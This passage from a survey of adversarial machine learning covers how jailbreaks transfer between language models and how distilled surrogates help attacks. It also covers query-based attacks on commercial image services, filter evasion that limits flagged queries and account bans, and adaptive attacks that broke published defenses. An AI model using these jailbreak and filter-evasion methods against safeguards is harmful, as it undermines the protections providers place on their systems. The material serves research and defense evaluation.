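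Adding Guanaco as a surrogate raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. With so few suffixes, some of the difference may be due to chance in the search. Searching for too long could also make the attack less effective on other models. In one run, success against closed models rose during the first half and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates leveled off, which suggests that the suffix had begun to fit the surrogates too closely. The Demontis group saw a similar problem with complex surrogates.

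Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may partly explain why the attacks succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues point out that Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Earlier work on images had found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its distilled copy. But PaLM-2 and Claude 1 also complied fairly often without any such link to Vicuna, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model, so Claude 2's low rate may partly reflect a defense that the surrogate models lacked.

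Zou and colleagues sometimes got past Claude 2's resistance by manually adding a word game that replaced key terms in the request. One of the researchers also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through. Both methods rely on seeing the replies and adjusting. The researchers told the companies before publication and expected the published examples to stop working, so the success rates describe models available by mid-2023 and don't show how well the attacks work on current ones.

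### When transfer between language models holds

Zou and colleagues proposed testing their explanation by distilling other closed models and checking whether attacks transferred better from the distilled copies. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a version of this test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using open-weight models in place of the closed ones.

They first measured ordinary transfer among 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each input. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how useful and harmful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the first model by the average of its ten scores, and its success on the second by the highest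 of the ten.

Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models are. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that each model represents most similarly in its internal activations, then calculated how much the two models' sets overlap. Strong jailbreaks transferred well in every pair of very similar models. Transfer was also good in some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity didn't reliably protect a target. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

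The distillation experiment follows the 2016 method but uses replies instead of labels. Angell and colleagues collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a model from another family to imitate them. They included the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests in the training data, because further training can weaken refusals and they needed a surrogate with safeguards to attack. The target never received a harmful request, so a provider watching for abuse would find little suspicious in the content of the queries, though 52,000 queries is far more than the 800 that were enough for digits.

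After distillation, both existing jailbreaks and new ones optimized on the surrogate transferred better in all three model pairs tested. With Gemma-2 27B as the target and Qwen-2.5 14B as the surrogate, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Distilling between two models of the same family barely changed their similarity.

Angell and colleagues take this to mean that jailbreaks exploit flaws in representations that models share. The evidence that distillation helps the attacker is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Similarity between the models' representations jumped early in training and then leveled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. They attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer. Imitating the target may also have changed the surrogate in other ways that affect transfer.

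Transfer is much less dependable for models that take images as well as text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 such models. Despite considerable effort, the researchers found no altered images that broadly transferred between models and made them answer harmful requests. Attacks transferred partially between models that started from identical weights and differed only in how much further training they received, or on what data. Sharing initial weights was not enough for transfer when one model was trained in one stage and the other in two.

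The researchers suspect that whether an attack transfers depends heavily on how a model feeds image information into its language component. They also suggest that an image has so many adjustable pixels that the optimizer can find a solution that works on only one model, while a short string of text leaves less room for this. Under either explanation, the result limits the Papernot and Zou findings, because a surrogate of the same general kind is sometimes useless.

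Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks written for large language models also work on small ones, and whether a safeguard in front of the large model could exploit this. In one example, a prompt produced for Llama-3 70B also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125m, a model several hundred times smaller. If this happened reliably, a provider could run a suspicious prompt on a small model first. This defense would depend on the same similarity between models that helps attackers, and attackers would have a reason to look for prompts that fool only the large model.

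### Closed models with open relatives

For a model that users reach only through an interface, "black-box" correctly describes the attacker's access to the target but leaves out their access to other models. Zou and colleagues had no access to the weights of GPT-3.5, but they had all the weights of a model trained on its replies. A more informative description would be white-box access to a model distilled from the target, plus up to four attempts on the target whose results the attacker can see.

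The provider only partly controls whether such a related model exists. It can choose not to publish a smaller model from the same family. It has less control over customers who train on its model's replies, as Vicuna's developers did, and the 52,000 harmless questions in the distillation experiment would look much like ordinary use. Secret weights therefore protect the model only as long as no one has a good enough approximation of it. Claude 2's low attack success rate shows that this protection can be considerable when the surrogates are a poor match, though the filter in front of Claude 2 makes the size of the effect impossible to judge.

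An attacker also can't learn about defenses outside the target model, such as a filter on incoming requests, by studying a related model. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because a surrogate distilled from the target's replies can inherit the target's weaknesses, while the provider can change the filter separately. To get past the filter, an attacker has to learn about it from the target's replies.

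## How much a model's reply tells an attacker

An attacker without a good surrogate can still use the target's replies. Papernot and colleagues used them to train a copy of the target. An attacker can also work without a copy by changing the input, looking at the reply, and changing the input again in whichever direction seems to help. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers did this to image services from Google, Clarifai, Microsoft and Face++. The number of queries they needed depended on how much detail each reply contained and how well their algorithms used it.

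### The ladder of replies

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently. One of the things he wants them to specify is whether the attacker sees only the predicted class or the probabilities too. In practice there are more than two possibilities. From most to least informative, a service can return:

- Every score. The attacker sees a probability for each label the model can assign.
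- The top few scores. Google Cloud Vision returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that did not add up to one.
- Ranked labels without scores, as in the tags that Google Photos added to users' pictures.
- One label.
- A yes-or-no verdict. A social network, for example, either publishes a picture or blocks it.
- Nothing, which leaves the attacker to rely on transfer.

Score-based attacks use the numbers in a model's reply, while decision-based attacks use only labels or verdicts. The number of possible answers doesn't determine which kind of attack is possible. Clarifai's nudity detector had only two possible answers, but it returned a probability, so an attacker could use a score-based attack.

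An attacker who has the weights can compute the scores, and one who has the scores can work out the label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, in *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, use this relation to define formally when one attacker knows more than another. They also limit how many queries an attacker can make for scores or labels, while an attacker with the weights needs no queries. Their ordering doesn't settle whether ten scores are more useful to an attacker than a million labels.

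### Estimating the gradient from scores

When the spam filter with three features reported its score, four queries revealed its gradient: one for the original message and one for each feature, raised slightly. This is the method of finite differences. A neural network's score is curved, so attackers usually prefer the central difference, which queries on both sides of the input:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

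Here f is the score, h is a small step, and eᵢ changes only feature i. The attacker needs two queries for each feature. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries. The gradient changes with the image, so the attacker has to estimate it again at every step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives the limit for Google's vision service as 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, one step would take almost three hours.

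Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced this cost by changing all the pixels at once. They add random noise u to the whole image, then subtract the same noise from the original, and compare the two scores. The difference shows how steeply the score rises in the direction u. Repeating this for n random directions and averaging gives an estimate of the gradient:

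g ≈ (1/n) Σ uᵢ · [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

where σ sets the size of the noise.

The spam filter's true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). The spammer first tries the direction (1, 1, −1), which adds sales words and ordinary words and removes links. The score rises by 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per unit of movement. Multiplying the direction by this rise gives a first estimate of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), with two of the three signs wrong. The direction (1, −1, 1) gives a rise of 3.5 and a second estimate of (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1.5, 1.5). All three signs are now right, and the cosine between the average and the true gradient is 0.94, so a step along the average changes the score 94% as much as a step of the same length chosen by someone who knows the weights.

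With three features the spammer gains nothing by this, since four queries were already enough for the exact gradient. With a large image it saves many queries, because the attacker can stop long before the estimate is accurate. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a classifier of 299 × 299 pixel images, for which central differences would need 536,406 queries per step. They used 50 noisy copies of the image instead. An estimate from 50 copies is very rough, but the attack takes only a small step before making a new one. Over hundreds of steps the random errors tend to cancel, while the components along the true gradient add up.

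The attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, chosen at random, without changing any pixel by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is harder than causing just any mistake. When the attacker could see the score for every label, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images and took a median of 11,550 queries.

### When the reply leaves out most of the scores

If a service returns scores for only its top few labels, the attacker can't start from a picture of skiers and raise its score for "dog", because "dog" isn't on the list. Ilyas and colleagues start from a picture of a dog instead. They then alternate between blending in as much of the skiing picture as they can while keeping "dog" on the list, and adjusting the pixels to push the score for "dog" back up. The picture ends up looking like the skiers, but the service still labels it "dog".

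When even that score is missing, the attack estimates a substitute by making 50 copies of the current image, adding random noise to each, and counting how many the classifier still gives the label the attacker wants. An image that keeps the label in 45 of 50 noisy copies is probably farther from the decision boundary than one that keeps it in 30, so the count can serve as a score. If the service ranks several labels, the substitute score also rises when the wanted label ranks higher. The drawback is that each substitute score takes 50 queries, and each gradient estimate needs many scores.

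| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only rate comes from 100 images, and the other two from 1,000. When the model returned only the top score, the attack needed about four times as many queries, and when it returned no scores, the number rose another 54-fold. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries to its nudity detector after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all the scores, $113 with one score and $6,500 with none.

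Ilyas and colleagues tried the method for partial scores on Google Cloud Vision, whose full list of labels was unknown to them. They produced a picture that still looked like skiers but that Google labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. The pixel limit was 0.1, twice that of the other experiments. They did not report how many queries the attack took or how often it succeeded, so the result shows only that the attack is possible on a commercial service.

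Two later papers attacked the same service and did measure this. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used the returned scores to push an image's three top labels off the list. This worked 70% of the time within 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for a rival method. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined queries with transfer from 20 surrogate models, and changed the top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. Its goal was easier than that of the other two attacks, because any new top label counted as a success. Still, the drop from thousands of queries to three shows how much a good set of surrogates can reduce the number of queries needed.

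### Finding the boundary from labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for the label-only case. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original and makes it more like the original, whereas most attacks start from the original and change it until the classifier makes a mistake. The starting image may be random noise or, if the attacker wants a particular label, any picture that the classifier gives that label.

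Each step moves the image a little in a random direction that keeps it at the same distance from the original, then a little toward the original. If the classifier still gives the label the attacker wants, the attack keeps the new image; otherwise it goes back to the previous one. It adjusts the size of the random moves so that about half of them succeed, the rate expected close to a fairly flat boundary. The image therefore wanders along the boundary, getting closer to the original.

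On one ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack produced adversarial images about as close to the originals as those from attacks that used the model's weights. But it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to notice can stop much sooner.

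Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognized brand names and one that recognized celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the attack did not use them. These models were harder to fool than the laboratory ones, as most images needed larger changes and some had slightly visible noise. The researchers show five examples for each model but give no success rate.

The Boundary Attack discards every move that fails, although a failed move also says something about where the boundary is. HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues developed, uses both kinds. It repeats three operations:

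1. Search between the current image and the original for a point on the boundary. The attack tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and tests the midpoint of that half.
2. Make about 100 small random changes at that point, more in later rounds, and record which of them the classifier gets wrong. Average the changes, counting those that kept the mistake as positive and those that lost it as negative. The result approximates the direction of the gradient.
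3. Take a large step in that direction, halving it until the classifier still makes the mistake. Then start again.

A spammer who sees only which folder a message lands in could do the same. The advertisement has feature values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and an ordinary message with values 0, 0.9 and 0 reaches the inbox. The message halfway between them has values 0.25, 0.6 and 0.2 and a score of exactly zero. Ten verdicts are enough to find a point where the score crosses zero to within a thousandth of the distance between the two messages. The spammer can then try small changes from that point in the same two directions as before. Both send the message to the spam folder, although the second raises the score seven times as much as the first. The average of the two directions is (1, 0, 0). The spammer has learned that sales words count against a message, but nothing yet about the other two features.

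The next table gives the typical change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, for the median of 100 ImageNet images. The figures are converted from the total distances that Chen and colleagues report.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 58 | 47 |
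| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 54 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 27 | 7.2 |

Every image in a decision-based attack fools the classifier from the start, and the queries only make the change smaller. *QEBA* (2020) shows examples of unfinished attacks on the Face++ service for comparing faces and Microsoft's Azure service for detecting them. After the same number of calls, HopSkipJump's images for Face++ still contained two pairs of eyes, and those for Azure had faint cat ears behind a human face, while *QEBA*'s images were smoother and had smaller changes.

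These results suggest that label-only attacks in 2018 needed so many queries partly because their algorithms were inefficient. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries to obtain a chosen label within a limit of 0.05 per pixel. A year later, HopSkipJump used 20,000 queries and only labels to get half its images to a chosen label with no pixel changed by more than 0.091. The classifiers differed and the changes were larger, but the attack used less than 1% of the queries. RayS, a 2020 method that accepts any wrong label and searches only directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, needed a median of 328 queries to succeed within a limit of about 0.03. Hiding scores therefore gives a provider some protection, but a better algorithm can remove much of it.

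### Feedback from language models

With a language model, the reply itself is text, and the provider may add logits (the raw numbers behind each choice of word) or the model's written reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured what these extras are worth to an attacker. They describe an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden fact T, such as whether a given prompt will get past the safeguards. If each reply carries I bits of information about T, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failure, the number of queries is roughly

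N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, log₂(1/ε) is about 10. An attacker would then need about 1,000 queries if each reply leaks a hundredth of a bit, and about 100 if each leaks a tenth of a bit.

The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a system prompt, and attempts to recover text that the developers had made the model forget. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only with jailbreaks. An attacker who saw just the answer needed about a thousand queries. Seeing logits reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. When the attacks adjusted each prompt to the previous replies, doubling the information in a reply roughly halved the number of queries on every model.

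Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a minimum that no attacker can beat, which can't be true in general. If T is a yes-or-no fact and one reply reveals it with certainty, that reply carries one bit and the attacker needs only one query, yet the formula gives a minimum of ten at a failure rate of one in a thousand. The measured pattern is better supported than the proof, though the researchers had to estimate the information in a reply by training another model, a method that can underestimate it.

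Extra detail in a model's reply helps an attacker only if the attack uses it. Access to logits, for example, made no difference to attackers who kept rephrasing the same request without looking at the replies.

A filter that only blocks or passes each request reveals much less per attempt, but an attacker who can make enough attempts can still use its yes-or-no answers to guide a search.

### What a query costs

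Rate limits slow these attacks but don't rule them out. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives the limits for Azure's face service as 20 requests a minute on the free tier and, by default, 10 a second for paying customers. A paying customer could make 11,550 queries in about 20 minutes and 2.7 million in a little over three days. On the free tier, the smaller attack would take almost 10 hours and the larger one 94 days.

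Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure anyway. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday pictures, but it may suspend an account that uploads several its filter recognizes as pornographic. They therefore separate the two kinds of query:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

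where Q_flagged counts the queries that the filter catches, c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of getting caught. In tests of five earlier decision-based attacks, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

Many of the flagged queries come from the search for the boundary. Suppose 1,000 equal steps separate a harmless picture from the forbidden one. Repeatedly testing the midpoint finds the boundary in about 10 queries, but the filter flags around half of them. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one step at a time may need 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. This is like the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where each flagged query is a broken egg and the attacker has only one egg. An attacker who can accept two flagged queries can move in strides of about 32 steps until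 the filter flags one, then go back over the last stride one step at a time. This takes at most about 63 queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues built this search into RayS and tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images. To avoid collecting new pornographic images, they used 200 pictures from the research dataset ImageNet that another classifier had confidently labeled as unsafe for work. The modified attack needed 311 queries to reach a given size of change to the image, and the detector flagged 79 of them. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandons each account at that point would use up about 12 accounts with the modified attack and about 25 with the original.

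The trade is worse for attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. The stealthiest versions of these attacks made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one. The researchers guess from Meta's and Twitter's rules that the ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, but they had to guess because platforms reveal little about their filters.

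Counting flagged queries also changes how the types of reply rank in usefulness to an attacker. A score-based attack usually starts from the forbidden picture and searches outward from it, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. A decision-based attack can stay on the harmless side of the filter's decision boundary for most of its search. The attack that needs the fewest queries may therefore lose the attacker the most accounts.

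A provider can also look for patterns across queries. HopSkipJump sends a hundred or more near-copies of one image in each round, which few ordinary customers do. Chen and colleagues expected that services might treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two published detectors that monitor sequences of queries, but they designed their attacks to avoid only the simpler check on flagged content. Their search would probably be easier for a sequence detector to catch, because it replaces a few flagged queries with many nearly identical harmless ones. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but this would work only if the provider checks each account separately.

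### When more detail adds nothing

Extra detail can't hurt an ideal attacker, who can ignore it, but it can mislead a particular attack method, as the target's own gradients did in Papernot and colleagues' experiment with gradient masking. Brendel and colleagues found the same problem with defensive distillation, which also masks gradients. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on a defended digit classifier, but the Boundary Attack still fooled it with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended one.

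In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the model's training data. If the model was trained only on people with a certain disease, a yes reveals the patient's diagnosis. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so the attacker can use the loss as a clue. For a classifier, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. The attacker guesses that records with a loss below some cutoff were in the training data.

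An attacker who sees only labels can guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. If a model is right about all its training records and 80% of others, this guess is correct 60% of the time on an even mix of the two, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With more queries, the attacker can improve the guess by using HopSkipJump to measure how far a record is from the decision boundary and treating a large distance as a sign of high confidence. As in the attacks on images, the attacker uses labels to make up for the missing score.

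Researchers disagree about whether an attacker who already has the exact loss gains anything from also having the weights. Earlier work claimed that black-box access was enough for the best possible membership inference. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the best attack does need the weights when the model was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights a little at a time using small batches of examples.

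Roughly, the loss is a single number, and two records can have the same loss even though training on one would have moved the weights much farther than training on the other. Only someone with the weights can check for this difference. Suri and colleagues' attack does so with the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the loss changes as each weight changes. They conclude that attackers and auditors "may be able to benefit" from the weights, but leave open how large the benefit is in practice.

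## Image-classifier defenses tested by attackers who knew them

An attacker can have a model's weights without knowing that its owner has added a defense, or how that defense works. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers retested 32 published defenses for image classifiers, using attacks designed against each one. Nearly all gave much less protection than their inventors had reported.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

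Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten proposals from seven papers. Most were detectors, which try to recognize that someone has altered an image so that the system can reject it. They tested the proposals against three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that there is a detector.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
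- The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Biggio and colleagues had distinguished attackers with "perfect" knowledge of the classifier from those with "limited" knowledge. Here, attackers differ in what they know about the defense.

All three attackers look for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label t. They minimize

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

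Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and Z the classifier's logits. The first part keeps the change small. The second part falls as the logit for t rises relative to the others, and stops falling once its lead reaches κ. When κ is zero, the altered image only just gets the wrong label, while a large κ makes the classifier mislabel it with high confidence. The constant c balances the two parts.

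The perfect-knowledge attacker builds the detector into this search. Suppose the detector outputs a number D that is positive when it classifies an image as altered. Carlini and Wagner gave the classifier an extra label, "altered", with a logit of (D + 1) times the highest ordinary logit. If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra label's logit is 12, so the image is labeled "altered". If D is −0.3, the extra logit is only 7, and the image keeps its ordinary label. Any image that this combined classifier labels t therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

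The table shows four of the detectors, with sizes of change given as average total distances. Most results are for handwritten digits, and the photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object.

| Detector | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra label for altered images | 98.5% detected | Attack always works; change grows from 2.05 to 2.26 | Attack works 98% of the time |
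| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms (photographs) | Attack evades it completely; change grows from 0.169 to 0.227 (photographs) | Attack works 84% of the time, or 98% with larger changes |
| Check that the image resembles training images with the same label | Detects altered digits but not photographs | Attack works; change grows from 2.05 to 3.81 | Same as perfect knowledge |
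| Check that the label is stable when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 75% detected (95% for photographs) | Attack works 98% of the time; change grows from 2.05 to 3.68 | Attack works 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger |

Six of the ten proposals did significantly worse than claimed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, mainly because their inventors had tested them against weaker attacks. The detector that reads inner layers, for instance, had caught 99% of images made with simple methods. Another detector worked on images of digits, but only because their border pixels are almost always black and typical attacks changed them.

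Five proposals added no protection against the perfect-knowledge attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Attackers without the trained detector did almost as well, because they could train their own and rely on their attacks transferring to the original. Having 5% of the training data was enough to defeat the check against training images.

Carlini and Wagner had perfect knowledge of the random check, but when they combined it with the classifier in the usual way, the check still detected 60% of the altered images. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken, because it made the necessary change to photographs about five times as large, though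 still too small to see.

### Defenses that hide the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, all presented as robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a form of gradient masking in which the design of the defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The paper describes three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way around each.

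**Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no useful slope. Suppose the spam filter rounds each feature to the nearest tenth before scoring a message. A tiny change to a feature usually leaves the score exactly the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A spammer who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, which again gives 2, −1 and 0.5. The changes that got the advertisement through before still work.

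Athalye and colleagues call the general version Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the complete defense to see what it does to an input, but substitutes a smooth approximation for the awkward step when calculating the gradient. If g is a step that barely changes its input, as rounding or noise removal does, and f is the classifier, then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

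One of the defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on altered photographs, or 80% when they also used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by approximating the encoding's sudden jumps with gradual slopes, which reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less accurate on altered images.

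**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. One method resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Its inventors tested attacks on a few fixed combinations of size and border, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on all the combinations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, in which the attacker samples the random choices many times and follows the average gradient. This produced images that fooled the classifier under nearly any choice, reducing accuracy to zero. The attacker knew how the defense made its random choices, but not which ones it would make.

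**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defense repeats a calculation many times. Over 100 repetitions, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 each time shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while multiplying by 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger. The attacker can avoid the repetitions by changing what they search over, which is called reparameterization. For example, if a defense cleans each image by replacing it with the nearest picture that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search only among the generator's pictures, since a perfect cleaning step would leave those unchanged.

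Athalye and colleagues found such pictures for a defense called Defense-GAN, but its cleaning step was imperfect and altered some of them anyway. A second attack, which approximated the gradient of the cleaning step, succeeded 45% of the time. They therefore broke Defense-GAN only partially, but they broke the other six of the seven defenses completely. The remaining two of the nine used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what their inventors had claimed.

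### When the attacker who knows less does better

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack must be at least as good as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack does better in a test, the white-box attack in that test was not the best available, and its results make the defense look stronger than it is.

The published results for thermometer encoding already showed this warning sign. The inventors' white-box attack left the classifier 80% accurate, but images built on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with the weights could have used those images too, so the defense's accuracy against a white-box attacker was at most 67%. The retest brought it down to 30%.

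In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) noted that black-box attacks sometimes do better than white-box ones, so they tested their defense against both. Testing both is sensible, but when a black-box attack does better, the defense also needs to be tested against a stronger white-box attack.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

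By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these evaluations were good enough. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas and got around all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. The inventors of twelve defenses accepted that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the defenses at random, but they reported on every one they selected.

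The papers had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defense. A detector called The Odds are Odd shows why this can fail. It relies on the idea that noise affects altered images more than ordinary ones. For each image, it compares the lead of the top logit over another logit with the average lead after adding random noise:

drop = lead on the image − average lead with noise

If the drop exceeds a cutoff, the detector rejects the image. Suppose the cutoff is 1, and noise lowers an ordinary image's lead from 5 to 4.5, a drop of 0.5. An attack that makes the smallest possible change produces an image only just over the decision boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise pushes it back across, giving an average lead of −2 and a drop of 2.1, so the detector rejects it. An attack that pushes confidence as high as it can might produce a lead of 30 that falls to 22, a drop of 8, so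 the detector rejects that image too.

The inventors had tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise to make the altered image more stable, but it still pushed confidence as high as it could. In the example, even if the lead with noise rose to 27, the drop would be 3, and the detector would still reject the image.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out from the formula that the altered image needed an ordinary lead as well as ordinary stability. They took an unaltered image x* from a different class and searched for a small change that would give the original image the same logits, by minimizing

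‖Z(x′) − Z(x*)‖²

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, compared with the 71.4% its inventors had claimed. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, a lower rate than that at which it wrongly flagged ordinary images.

The inventors knew their detector at least as well as the people who broke it, yet they had adapted the attack to the noise but not to the other half of the formula.

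Another defense, k-Winners Take All, deliberately made the gradient useless by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Its inventors considered the strongest black-box attack to be crafting images against an independently trained copy of the model and transferring them. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average gradient around each image from 20,000 randomly altered copies of it. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to zero without it.

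Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could automate them. Agents were given the paper and code for each defense, which is about as much as an attacker could know. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but 13% of 51 real implementations, and the best result on the real ones was 21%. Adding a published attack on the defense to the agent's instructions made no significant difference. The tests used models available by March 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

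### The evaluation rules

Most of these failures were avoidable with known techniques. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues set out how to test a defense:

- Follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the defense. Random numbers chosen afresh for each input can stay secret.
- Attack the complete system, with an objective designed for that defense. Running existing attacks with their usual settings isn't enough.
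- Check that the attacks behave as they should. Many steps should work better than one, and larger changes better than smaller ones. With no limit on the change, the attack should always succeed. White-box attacks should beat transfer and query attacks on nearly every image.
- Count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools half the images and another fools the other half, each appears to leave 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves none.
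- Publish the code and the trained model.

The guide warns against treating its full checklist as proof, since a useless defense could probably pass every item.

In the guide, Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying zero-knowledge attackers, who don't know about the defense. They call resisting such attackers "an absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner included them in their 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even against them. According to the guide, they regret not making this clear and don't want other researchers to cite their paper in support of such tests.

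Publishing the code also makes it easier for outsiders to learn how a defense works. Seven of the ten defenses in the 2017 study had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they tested. Researchers retested language-model defenses in a similar way in 2025.

### How much a real attacker knows

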